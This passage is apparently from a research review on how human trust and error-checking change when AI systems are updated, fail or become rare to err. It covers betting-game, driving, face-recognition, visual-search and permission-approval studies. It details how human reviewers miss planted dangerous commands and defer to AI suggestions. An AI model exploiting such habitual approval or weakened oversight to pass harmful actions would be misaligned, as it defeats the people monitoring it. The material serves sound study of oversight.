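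The students and Holland and Neyedli's participants all had feedback after every trial, so something else must explain the different results. One possible explanation is that the adviser's reliability often changed by 20 to 60 points at once, while the colour aid's changed in steps of ten. Another is that the students answered a more precise question. Someone who has just seen ten correct answers in a row knows which way to move a probability, but responding to "I can trust the automated system" requires a general verdict, which people may not want to revise whenever the aid improves a little. An experiment in which participants answered both questions about the same aid could separate these explanations.

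### Sudden failures

The Dalhousie aid changed gradually. When a system fails suddenly, trust usually drops straight away, but experiments disagree about how long the damage lasts.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game with 60 questions. Players saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't look up the answers. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and usually expressed more confidence when it was right, but for one group of players it gave wrong answers with high confidence on questions 11 to 15.

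Players who saw these five errors later bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in a control group. When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no statistically reliable effect, but three lowered later bets. Players who had seen five errors were still betting only 5.3 cents on average after the 40th question, compared with 6.8 for players who had seen none.

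By that stage, the players who had seen five errors judged the AI's answers correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the others. They had relearned when to believe the AI but still bet less money. A correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who was more than 50% sure and cared only about their average winnings should have bet the full ten cents every time. Part of the gap in bets may therefore reflect caution.

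The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In a version of the game that mixed trivia with maths, the AI made its confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. A reviewer who reacted the same way to a run of bad photograph summaries would also become warier of text summaries, even if the system handled text as well as before.

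Drivers in a simulator regained trust much faster. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) studied 40 people in a simulated car that steered itself while they watched videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The researchers asked drivers over an intercom to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Among the 20 drivers whose car failed early in the drive, trust dropped immediately after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was already significantly higher than at the previous rating, and it later recovered fully. These drivers looked at the road more while the car was failing and went back to their videos just as quickly afterwards.

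How each system performed after its failures may explain much of the difference. The drivers saw the car run without further faults. The AI in the betting game went back to being wrong 30% of the time, so players saw about 13 more errors in the last 45 questions, any of which could have reminded them of the bad run. Ebinger and colleagues had also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so the drivers had only a short history with the version that failed.

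The timing of the trust question can also affect the result. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people how an AI had classified 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, and participants rated their trust once, at the end.

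Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when the last mistake was mild. The differences between individual conditions were statistically significant only in the military scenario, so the effect may depend on how much seems to be at stake.

Ebinger and colleagues found no effect of when a failure occurred. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that chance could easily produce. They compared ratings from just before and just after the failure, whereas Freel and colleagues collected ratings only at the end. A participant in Freel's study who saw a mistake on the first image therefore had 13 correct classifications to regain trust before giving a rating. Both results make sense if an error lowers trust by a similar amount whenever it happens and the loss then fades.

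People may also need time to adapt when a system gets worse and stays worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from a chess task in which the AI's advice got worse partway through. Players' performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered over the remaining ten trials.

Most of these results are compatible with the Dalhousie experiments, because a sudden failure is easier to notice than a gradual change. A driver will readily notice a car swerving into the next lane, but when an aid improves from 80% to 90%, the only difference is five fewer errors in a block of 50 trials. Holland and Neyedli's study with feedback is harder to reconcile with the betting game. Their participants watched an aid decline from perfect to useless without measurably lowering their trust, while three confident errors were enough to reduce the players'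 bets. The colour aid didn't state how confident it was, and its decline was gradual, but neither fact fully explains why trust didn't measurably fall.

### How far the results apply to reviewers

The Dalhousie participants were students, volunteers recruited through social media and paid online workers, and they had little at stake. Rittenberg and colleagues offered a bonus of five Canadian dollars, and Holland and colleagues offered two. A reviewer who is answerable for missed errors has a stronger reason to notice when a system changes. But that reviewer may also have used the old version for months, and new evidence would then have to outweigh much more experience than participants can build up in 300 trials.

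The colour task is unusual because people can't check the aid's answer. The picture disappears after 1.2 seconds, and most people can't be sure of a 51:49 split even while looking at it. An insurance reviewer can check a summary against the claim file, which puts them in a similar position to participants who received feedback. If they skip the check, they know as little about whether that summary is correct as participants who received no feedback, unless a customer complains.

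The aid was also much less reliable than most systems that companies deploy. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested a more realistic range. Their automation was 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% reliable in successive blocks, in rising or falling order. According to Rittenberg and colleagues, people in that study whose trust matched the automation's reliability hardly performed better or caught more of its failures than other people did. But Merritt and colleagues didn't report the rising and falling groups separately, so we can't tell from their study whether people tracked improvements less well than declines.

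All three Dalhousie studies measured trust with a single statement. This is practical when each person has to give 30 ratings, but flat ratings are as ambiguous as the unchanged reports in the study by Biswas and colleagues. The switching measure avoids that problem, and it changed only slightly.

The instructions also differed from what a reviewer would hear about a model update. Rittenberg and colleagues told participants that conditions at a new location might affect the aid, so participants had reason to expect its accuracy to vary, but not to think that anyone had replaced it with a better one. Reviewers do have reason to think so when a supplier announces an update.

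## Experiments in which one model is replaced by another

In most of the experiments so far, only the machine's accuracy changed. A new model can also fail on different cases, produce more or less output, or explain its answers differently. Researchers have studied how people respond to such replacements, both with and without telling them about the change.

### Replacements that nobody announced

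Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when one model silently replaces another. They asked 252 online participants to identify people in American Civil War portraits. For each portrait, a face-recognition model returned a ranked list of photos that might show the same person, and participants marked the ones they considered matches. Each participant did eight searches, and for each search the software randomly used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021.

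The newer model was much better at this task. At the same settings, it returned an average of 20 photos per search instead of 378, and it found 76% of the correct matches instead of 54%. After each search, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search. As a reminder, the screen showed how many photos each search had returned, how long it had taken and how accurate they had rated it.

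Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it hadn't. They seem to have tended to answer "different" either way, although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model stayed the same.

Participants apparently overlooked the best clue, the number of photos, since it didn't reliably predict their answers. The waiting time didn't either, although the researchers had added a 12-second delay to some searches. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each search seemed, which was a poor guide because almost every search used a new portrait and some portraits are harder to match than others. A reviewer faces the same problem when a bad batch of summaries could come from a new model or from unusually difficult claims.

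People can respond to a better model without realising that it is new. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the accuracy of the newer model's searches at 33.6 on average, compared with 18.3 for the older model's. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each of the newer model's searches, as expected with shorter lists. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how they worked. However, participants were rating single searches, and a general opinion formed over months may be harder to change.

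In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, participants spotted 62.6% of the correct matches on the newer model's lists, up from 56.1% (p = 0.003). The share of their chosen matches that were right stayed at about 81%. Mohanty and colleagues understate these results when they say in their summary that performance didn't measurably improve.

Those percentages also leave out correct matches that the model didn't list. The older model listed 54% of all correct matches, and participants spotted 56% of those, or about 30% of the total. The newer model listed 76%, and participants spotted 63% of those, or about 48% of the total. Multiplying averages like this is crude, but the person and the model together probably did much better after the replacement, mostly because the newer model listed more of the correct matches.

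### What experienced users made of a new model

Nobody in the online experiment had time to form habits around the old model. For a second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website the experiment imitated. The site had added the newer model alongside the older one in April 2023, with a button to switch between them. Users knew which model was which, but the researchers didn't tell them how either had performed in tests. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

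Users preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19. Seven of the ten users favoured the new model overall. One user preferred the old model partly because a match might be far down its long list, which made searching more enjoyable. A manager who saw this user avoiding the new model could easily mistake the preference for distrust.

The users also formed folk theories, or informal explanations of how the models worked. Some thought the old model was slower, perhaps because it returned so many more photos, but both took equally long. Two believed the old model gave extra weight to soldiers' hats. Another concluded that the new model could read words written on the photos.

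Such theories can affect how carefully people check. A user who thinks the model has read the name on a photo may treat a match as confirmed by both the name and the face, even though the model has compared only the faces. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common these beliefs are, but the volunteers were experienced users who knew about the change and had two weeks to compare the models.

### Noticing an improvement without trusting more

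People who notice that a system has improved don't necessarily report more trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 Mechanical Turk workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images on which a simulated system had drawn boxes meant to mark human faces. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for one group, stayed at 80% for another and fell from 90% to 70% for a third.

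About half of the participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this seem real. For these participants, each new round began with an announced update.

Participants noticed whether the system had got better or worse, but the direction of change had no statistically significant effect on their trust. They rated their trust only once, after the last round, by responding to three statements such as "The system performs reliably."

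Every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images, so anyone who gave all the images equal weight would have put the system's accuracy at 80%. But the participants who corrected boxes believed that the system was changing, so they had reason to give the last round more weight. With only 78 of these participants across the three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked results, whether or not the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors more easily when they have to fix them. If so, reviewers may underestimate a system partly because fixing its errors is their job. Only the people who made corrections had to wait and were told that the system would learn, so these differences could also have lowered their trust.

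A new model may also explain its answers differently. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports randomised experiments that varied how closely an AI's explanations after an update resembled its earlier ones. The experiments covered two kinds of decision, one of which participants knew more about. Changing the explanations didn't affect how readily people adopted the AI's recommendations, but it could change their trust and satisfaction by altering how accurate they thought the model was and how well the explanations fitted what they already knew. A reviewer's trust rating could therefore change after an update because the explanations differ, even if the reviewer accepts as many outputs as before.

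### Trust raised by an announcement

An announcement can raise trust more than the system's performance justifies. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge a simulated AI's labels for images. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as a circle or a horse, so errors were obvious. Others showed invented shapes or obscure animals, and participants had to decide whether to believe the AI.

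The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, four of the five groups in each task read a message from the AI containing an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or news that the underlying model had been updated. The fifth group saw no message.

When the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. It recovered only partly in the group that saw no message. In both tasks, people who read about an update ended with trust about 0.71 points higher than that group's, and their average trust rose above its level after the first phase. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so the update message added about as much trust as the fall in accuracy had removed.

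Some increase in trust was justified, since the AI did improve after the message. But it was no more accurate than in the first phase, so its accuracy gave people no reason to trust it more than they had then. One participant said, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." If the insurer's supplier announced a switch to a cheaper and less accurate model, reviewers might make the same assumption and relax their checks just as errors became more common. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the message always came before an improvement.

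The message also mentioned the loss of trust and the hope of regaining it, so a plain technical notice might have less effect. But the promise had the same structure and worked little better than no message, which suggests that the news of a technical change mattered most.

Pareek and colleagues also found that people used the AI's performance on familiar images to judge it on unfamiliar ones. The odds that a participant would accept a label for an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Judging the AI this way works well only if it is about equally reliable on both kinds of image, and an update can change that.

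### Judging an update from examples

A supplier could show reviewers examples of what has changed, but the choice of examples matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this with 280 people who supervised a software agent in a simple game. The agent moved around a board, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then picked a new policy, or set of rules for choosing moves, that best matched the corrections.

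Three groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. For a fourth group, the software installed each update automatically and only notified them. In that group, the new policy scored higher on the corrected board after 74% of updates, but its average score over 18 boards was higher after only 65%, so about a third of the updates brought no general improvement.

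The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. When the new policy was no better in general, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly kept the old policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board again.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that those people were careless. In the notice-only group, the success rate was 74% on the corrected board and 65% overall, so at least nine of every 35 updates without a general benefit must have looked like improvements on the corrected board. If the updates in the other groups were similar, many participants may have judged what they saw correctly and still made the wrong choice. Similarly, a reviewer who resubmits a claim that the old model got wrong can find out whether the new model gets it right, but not whether it now fails on others.

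Participants' satisfaction with the demonstrations did not reflect this difference. Average ratings were 4.98 for the corrected board and 4.90 for the board with the largest difference. People who saw the corrected board were more likely to agree that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

Solomon and colleagues had to score both policies on many boards to find the board with the largest difference. Anyone with those scores could simply tell reviewers which policy was better on average. A demonstration also shows reviewers where the policies differ, which they need to know if they check some cases more closely than others.

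### How a better model can make a team worse

What a reviewer has learned about where a model tends to fail can become harmful when the model changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update which makes an AI more accurate can reduce the accuracy of the person and the AI together. They also introduced the measure of compatibility, which as a formula is:

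compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 95, because it corrects nine of the old model's ten errors but makes four new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Compatibility is 86/90, or about 96%. Suppose the reviewer had learned exactly which ten cases the old model got wrong and checked only those, so that no errors got past them. If they keep the same routine after the update, they catch the one old error that remains but miss the four new ones. The number of errors that reach customers rises from zero to four, even though the model makes half as many.

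Few reviewers know a model that well. Suppose the routine catches a share d of the errors in those ten cases. Before the update, 10 × (1 − d) errors get through, and afterwards 4 + (1 − d) do, so the update lets more errors through if d is above 5/9, or about 56%. For a reviewer who caught only 30% of the old model's errors, the number getting through would fall from 7 to 4.7. The update is therefore worst for the reviewers who had learned the most about the old model. For someone who reads every case with equal care, it halves the number of errors that get through.

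A compatibility of 96% is close to the lowest value possible here, even though it sounds high. If the old model had been right on all five cases that the new model gets wrong, compatibility would still be 85/90, or 94%. For accurate models, the share of remaining errors that are new is more informative. In this example, it is four out of five.

Bansal and colleagues also examined models for three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can reduce the gain in accuracy. The developer can add this penalty, but an insurer that buys access to a finished model can't.

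The face-recognition experiment didn't show this kind of harm, but its participants had no established routine for the update to disrupt. In the diary study, one user found that a face ranked second on the old model's list was missing from the new model's list. If it was a true match, the new model had missed it, and so would a user who had stopped consulting the old model.

Mohanty and colleagues also describe a more dangerous case from September 2023, when Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software. One driver had to intervene when the car swerved towards the median at high speed, and other drivers reported similar problems. These reports don't establish that the previous version would have driven safely in the same places. But a driver who had learned to relax on that kind of road would have been slower to react.

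To measure compatibility, an organisation needs both models' answers to the same cases and the correct answers. It may not have long to collect the old model's answers. According to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten of the 15 models that one study used between 30 May and 11 June 2026 were no longer available by 17 August. An organisation that has saved the old model's outputs can still make the comparison after that model becomes unavailable.

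### How long knowledge of a model's weaknesses lasts

Reviewers also learn about weaknesses from published research, which may describe models they no longer use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results, estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026, and called the finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

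| Result | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Failing at instructions spread over several messages, inventing names of software packages, obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring its own output when judging, praising what the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

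Most of the expired findings described capability failures that newer models no longer show. Those that lasted were mostly about models' preferences and judgement. But only three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers or raters persisted or strengthened. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the 11 about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

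This suggests that each item on a reviewer's checklist needs a date and the name of the model it describes. A warning about letting a model grade its own work is likely to stay useful longer than an instruction to recheck the arithmetic, which may soon waste time. Most of the findings had weakened substantially or expired within 15 months of publication. Cawley reported a half-life of six weeks for developers' use of models. If the insurer's model changed that often, it would be replaced about ten times in 15 months. So a typical weakness might survive several updates, and throwing out the whole checklist after each one would discard useful warnings. But the reviewer can't tell from the average which items the latest update has made obsolete.

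An expired finding can still describe a serious risk. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Under Queen and Zou's rule, that finding would expire once the rate fell to 11%, when one citation in nine would still be fake. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the actual rate as at or near zero for the leading models in the study. But some models still invent citations, so a reviewer needs to know whether the model they use is one of them.

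Testing old findings also can't reveal failures that nobody had reported in earlier models. Measuring compatibility exposes the same gap. A reviewer who deletes every obsolete item from a checklist still has no item for the four cases in the example that only the new model gets wrong.

Checklist items drawn from new publications are often out of date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes a paper published three days after acceptance, when the newest model it had tested was already about 287 days old. Turner cites a PLOS One article from April 2026, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. A reviewer who added the article's findings to a checklist that month would have been preparing for the errors of a two-year-old model.

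## Whether reviewers still catch errors once errors are rare

A reviewer with an up-to-date checklist still has to stay alert to use it, and a better model gives them fewer reasons to stay alert. In most of the insurance example, the reviewer is assumed to catch the same share of errors before and after an update. If that share falls as errors become rarer, customers get only part of the improvement. Researchers have studied whether this happens in people who search images for weapons or tumours, in operators of automated equipment and, more recently, in people who oversee AI.

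### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report these figures and a similar result of their own in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

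When targets become rare, people are less willing to say that one is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects before deciding that there is nothing to find.

Some reluctance to raise an alarm is sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should reject a summary only if:

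how much likelier it looks to be faulty than correct > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a missed error)

Here e is the error rate, and the left-hand side compares how often faulty and correct summaries look this suspicious. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the right-hand side is 1 at a 10% error rate and 11 at a 1% error rate. The reviewer should therefore require 11 times as much evidence to reject a summary after the update.

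A simple example shows the effect on the detection rate. A reviewer gives each summary a suspicion score, which averages 0 for correct summaries and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer rejects every summary that scores above a cut-off. At a 10% error rate, the best cut-off is 1, which catches 84% of errors and wrongly rejects 16% of correct summaries. At a 1% error rate, the best cut-off is about 2.2, which catches 42% of errors and wrongly rejects 1.4% of correct summaries. Keeping the cut-off at 1 would catch about four more errors a week but would also wrongly reject about 143 more correct summaries.

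So a reviewer's detection rate can halve without any loss of skill or effort. But the reviewer can't count the errors they miss. If they catch about four of the ten errors, they may conclude that the error rate is 0.4% and raise the cut-off again, so that they catch only about a quarter of errors. Ending the search early is harder to defend, because the reviewer misses errors they would have recognised.

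### Slips, and errors of unfamiliar kinds

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses were slips in which people saw the target but had already given the wrong answer. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and other objects. Ten participants could not change their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, they initially missed 27% of the tools, but only 10% after making corrections.

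Nobody told participants when they had made a mistake, so they must have noticed many of the missed tools themselves. This suggests that letting reviewers take back an approval would be a simple safeguard. It would probably help most in fast work. Participants averaged less than three seconds per picture, whereas the insurance reviewer spends two minutes on a summary. Being able to take back an approval would do little for a developer who has approved a command that deletes files, since the command may run before they can change their mind.

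Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips of this kind explained misses in radiology, where people work more slowly, and cited a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Later research gives more reason to think the effect matters outside the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. They also list remedies that have failed, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at.

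Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by mixing in extra pictures with known targets, the visual-search equivalent of seeding errors. This helped mainly with targets that resembled the added ones, and their results suggest it worked because people came to expect more targets. If expectations matter this much, telling reviewers that a new model is 99% accurate could make them miss more errors from the first output they read.

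Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the rarest kinds of error. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's new model might make ten kinds of mistake, each in 0.1% of summaries, which would make each kind about as rare as the items players usually missed. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. Reviewers would also be unfamiliar with mistakes that only the new model makes.

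### Attention that goes elsewhere

Participants in visual-search experiments have only one task, but many reviewers have other work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on the related problems of complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and automation bias (giving its advice too much weight). They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

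Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. An employer therefore can't assume that telling reviewers to stay alert, or adding a second reviewer, will restore the old detection rate.

Moving attention away from a reliable system can still be the right decision. If the insurance reviewer also answers calls from customers, the calls may deserve more of their time once errors are rare. But the reviewer will judge the value of checking by the errors they find, so if they miss errors by checking carelessly, checking will seem even less worthwhile.

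In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) measured trust and checking over a simulated 28-day holiday. The 110 participants imagined that they had left a cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, they chose between a safari, shown as a short video with interesting facts, and a boring car trip to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The robot worked perfectly for the first three weeks. In the fourth, it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant chose the safari on all three.

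| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Over the first three weeks, participants checked about eight times on average. If each check revealed only that day's feeding, eight successes would rule out only failure rates above 31%, with 95% confidence. Most of the increase in trust came in the first week, after about three checks.

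Checks rose only slightly in the fourth week, although trust collapsed. The small rise doesn't show that people ignored the failure, because the week included days before they could have known about it. The warning came too late for many, and 58.2% of the cats died. If everyone had checked on a random third of the days, only about 30% would have missed all three failures. Some participants therefore probably checked much less often than average, and a team's average review rate could hide similar differences.

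Before the trip, participants watched a video of the robot either succeeding or failing. Trust started at 6.5 among those who saw it succeed and 3.5 among those who saw it fail, but a week later the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The video had no measurable effect on how often participants checked. A warning about a new model's weaknesses might likewise lose much of its effect after a week of error-free outputs.

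The participants were mostly students or people with an academic background, and no real cat was at risk. Ullrich and colleagues also made checking dull and skipping it fun, which exaggerates the temptation to skip checks for a reviewer whose job is to check, but perhaps not for one who has more interesting work waiting.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Software developers often oversee AI while doing something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before running each command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on what happens when one of the commands is dangerous.

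An outside research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides which actions can go ahead without a person's approval.

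Testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated check blocked it in 937 (89%). Readers can also use Anthropic's figures to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but just 5% of those it let through. A person who reviews only what an automated check has passed may therefore catch less than 13.6% of errors.

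Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's block rate didn't change with session length. The decline among testers fits habitual approval, in which people learn that the answer is nearly always yes and stop reading the question. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start, unless Anthropic or the vendor assigned the position of the command at random.

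Long sessions also can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. No group of testers saw dangerous commands frequently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from other causes. Some testers may have approved everything because they had no code or projects of their own to lose in the test environment. Others may not have understood the commands.

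Anthropic was reporting on its own product when it announced that it was making auto mode the default for many customers. The comparison covers only dangerous commands and leaves out how many harmless ones the check would have blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

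### How help from an AI can hide errors

An organisation might give reviewers an AI assistant to help them catch more errors. But the assistant may make the same mistakes as the system under review, particularly if both use the same model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how such help affects people's judgements.

They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. For some questions, raters decided whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other questions tested reasoning or factual knowledge. Some raters worked alone, some chose from up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had mostly filled in. The team took the most common answer among three raters for each question and kind of help.

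With Sonnet's suggestions, the raters' overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy held nearly steady because their accuracy rose on questions that Sonnet got right. Per 1,000 questions, the numbers of correct answers are roughly as follows.

| | Questions | Raters alone | Raters with suggestions |
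|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With the suggestions, raters gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. That net loss of eight would be small if the raters' job were simply to answer questions, and a manager who tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice it. But if their job were to catch Sonnet's errors, the 48 extra correct answers wouldn't help, since Sonnet already had those questions right, and the raters would have lost 44% of their useful corrections.

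The raters helped by Gemini showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, but the help looked successful because their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

One conversation in the study illustrates how suggestions can mislead. A chatbot answered a user's question as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet gave "not deceptive" more confidence but also listed the correct answer, with a reason. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose the wrong answer, even though the options were in random order and Sonnet's confidence in them was hidden.

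Shi and colleagues can't establish that the help caused the decline, because they collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. They also measured errors using each model's answers in a separate test, and those answers could differ from the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web in the test but not while helping raters.

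Errors weren't rare in this study either. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for models, and Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions. Their results therefore concern the effect of seeing a model's answer. That effect could further lower the share of errors reviewers catch when errors are also rare.

Wrong advice had a similar effect in two datasets that Liu analysed, lowering people's accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals judging skin conditions. In the art task, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. They may have been more sceptical in general, without being better at recognising which advice to reject. If so, making every reviewer more suspicious could catch more errors but also lead them to reject more correct advice, like lowering the cut-off in the suspicion-score example.

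The belief that an AI made a decision may alone discourage people from correcting it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought an AI had given it. The grading error was present in every case, so the difference came from what the teachers believed about its source.

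### Noticing errors and acting on them

People also miss many errors when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

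Even when the experts disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An organisation may therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers correct if it counts every error they notice as caught.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, of which two had an obvious defect, two had a silent one and two had none. Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They may have learned what to look for or come to expect defects, but differences between the tasks also affected the results.

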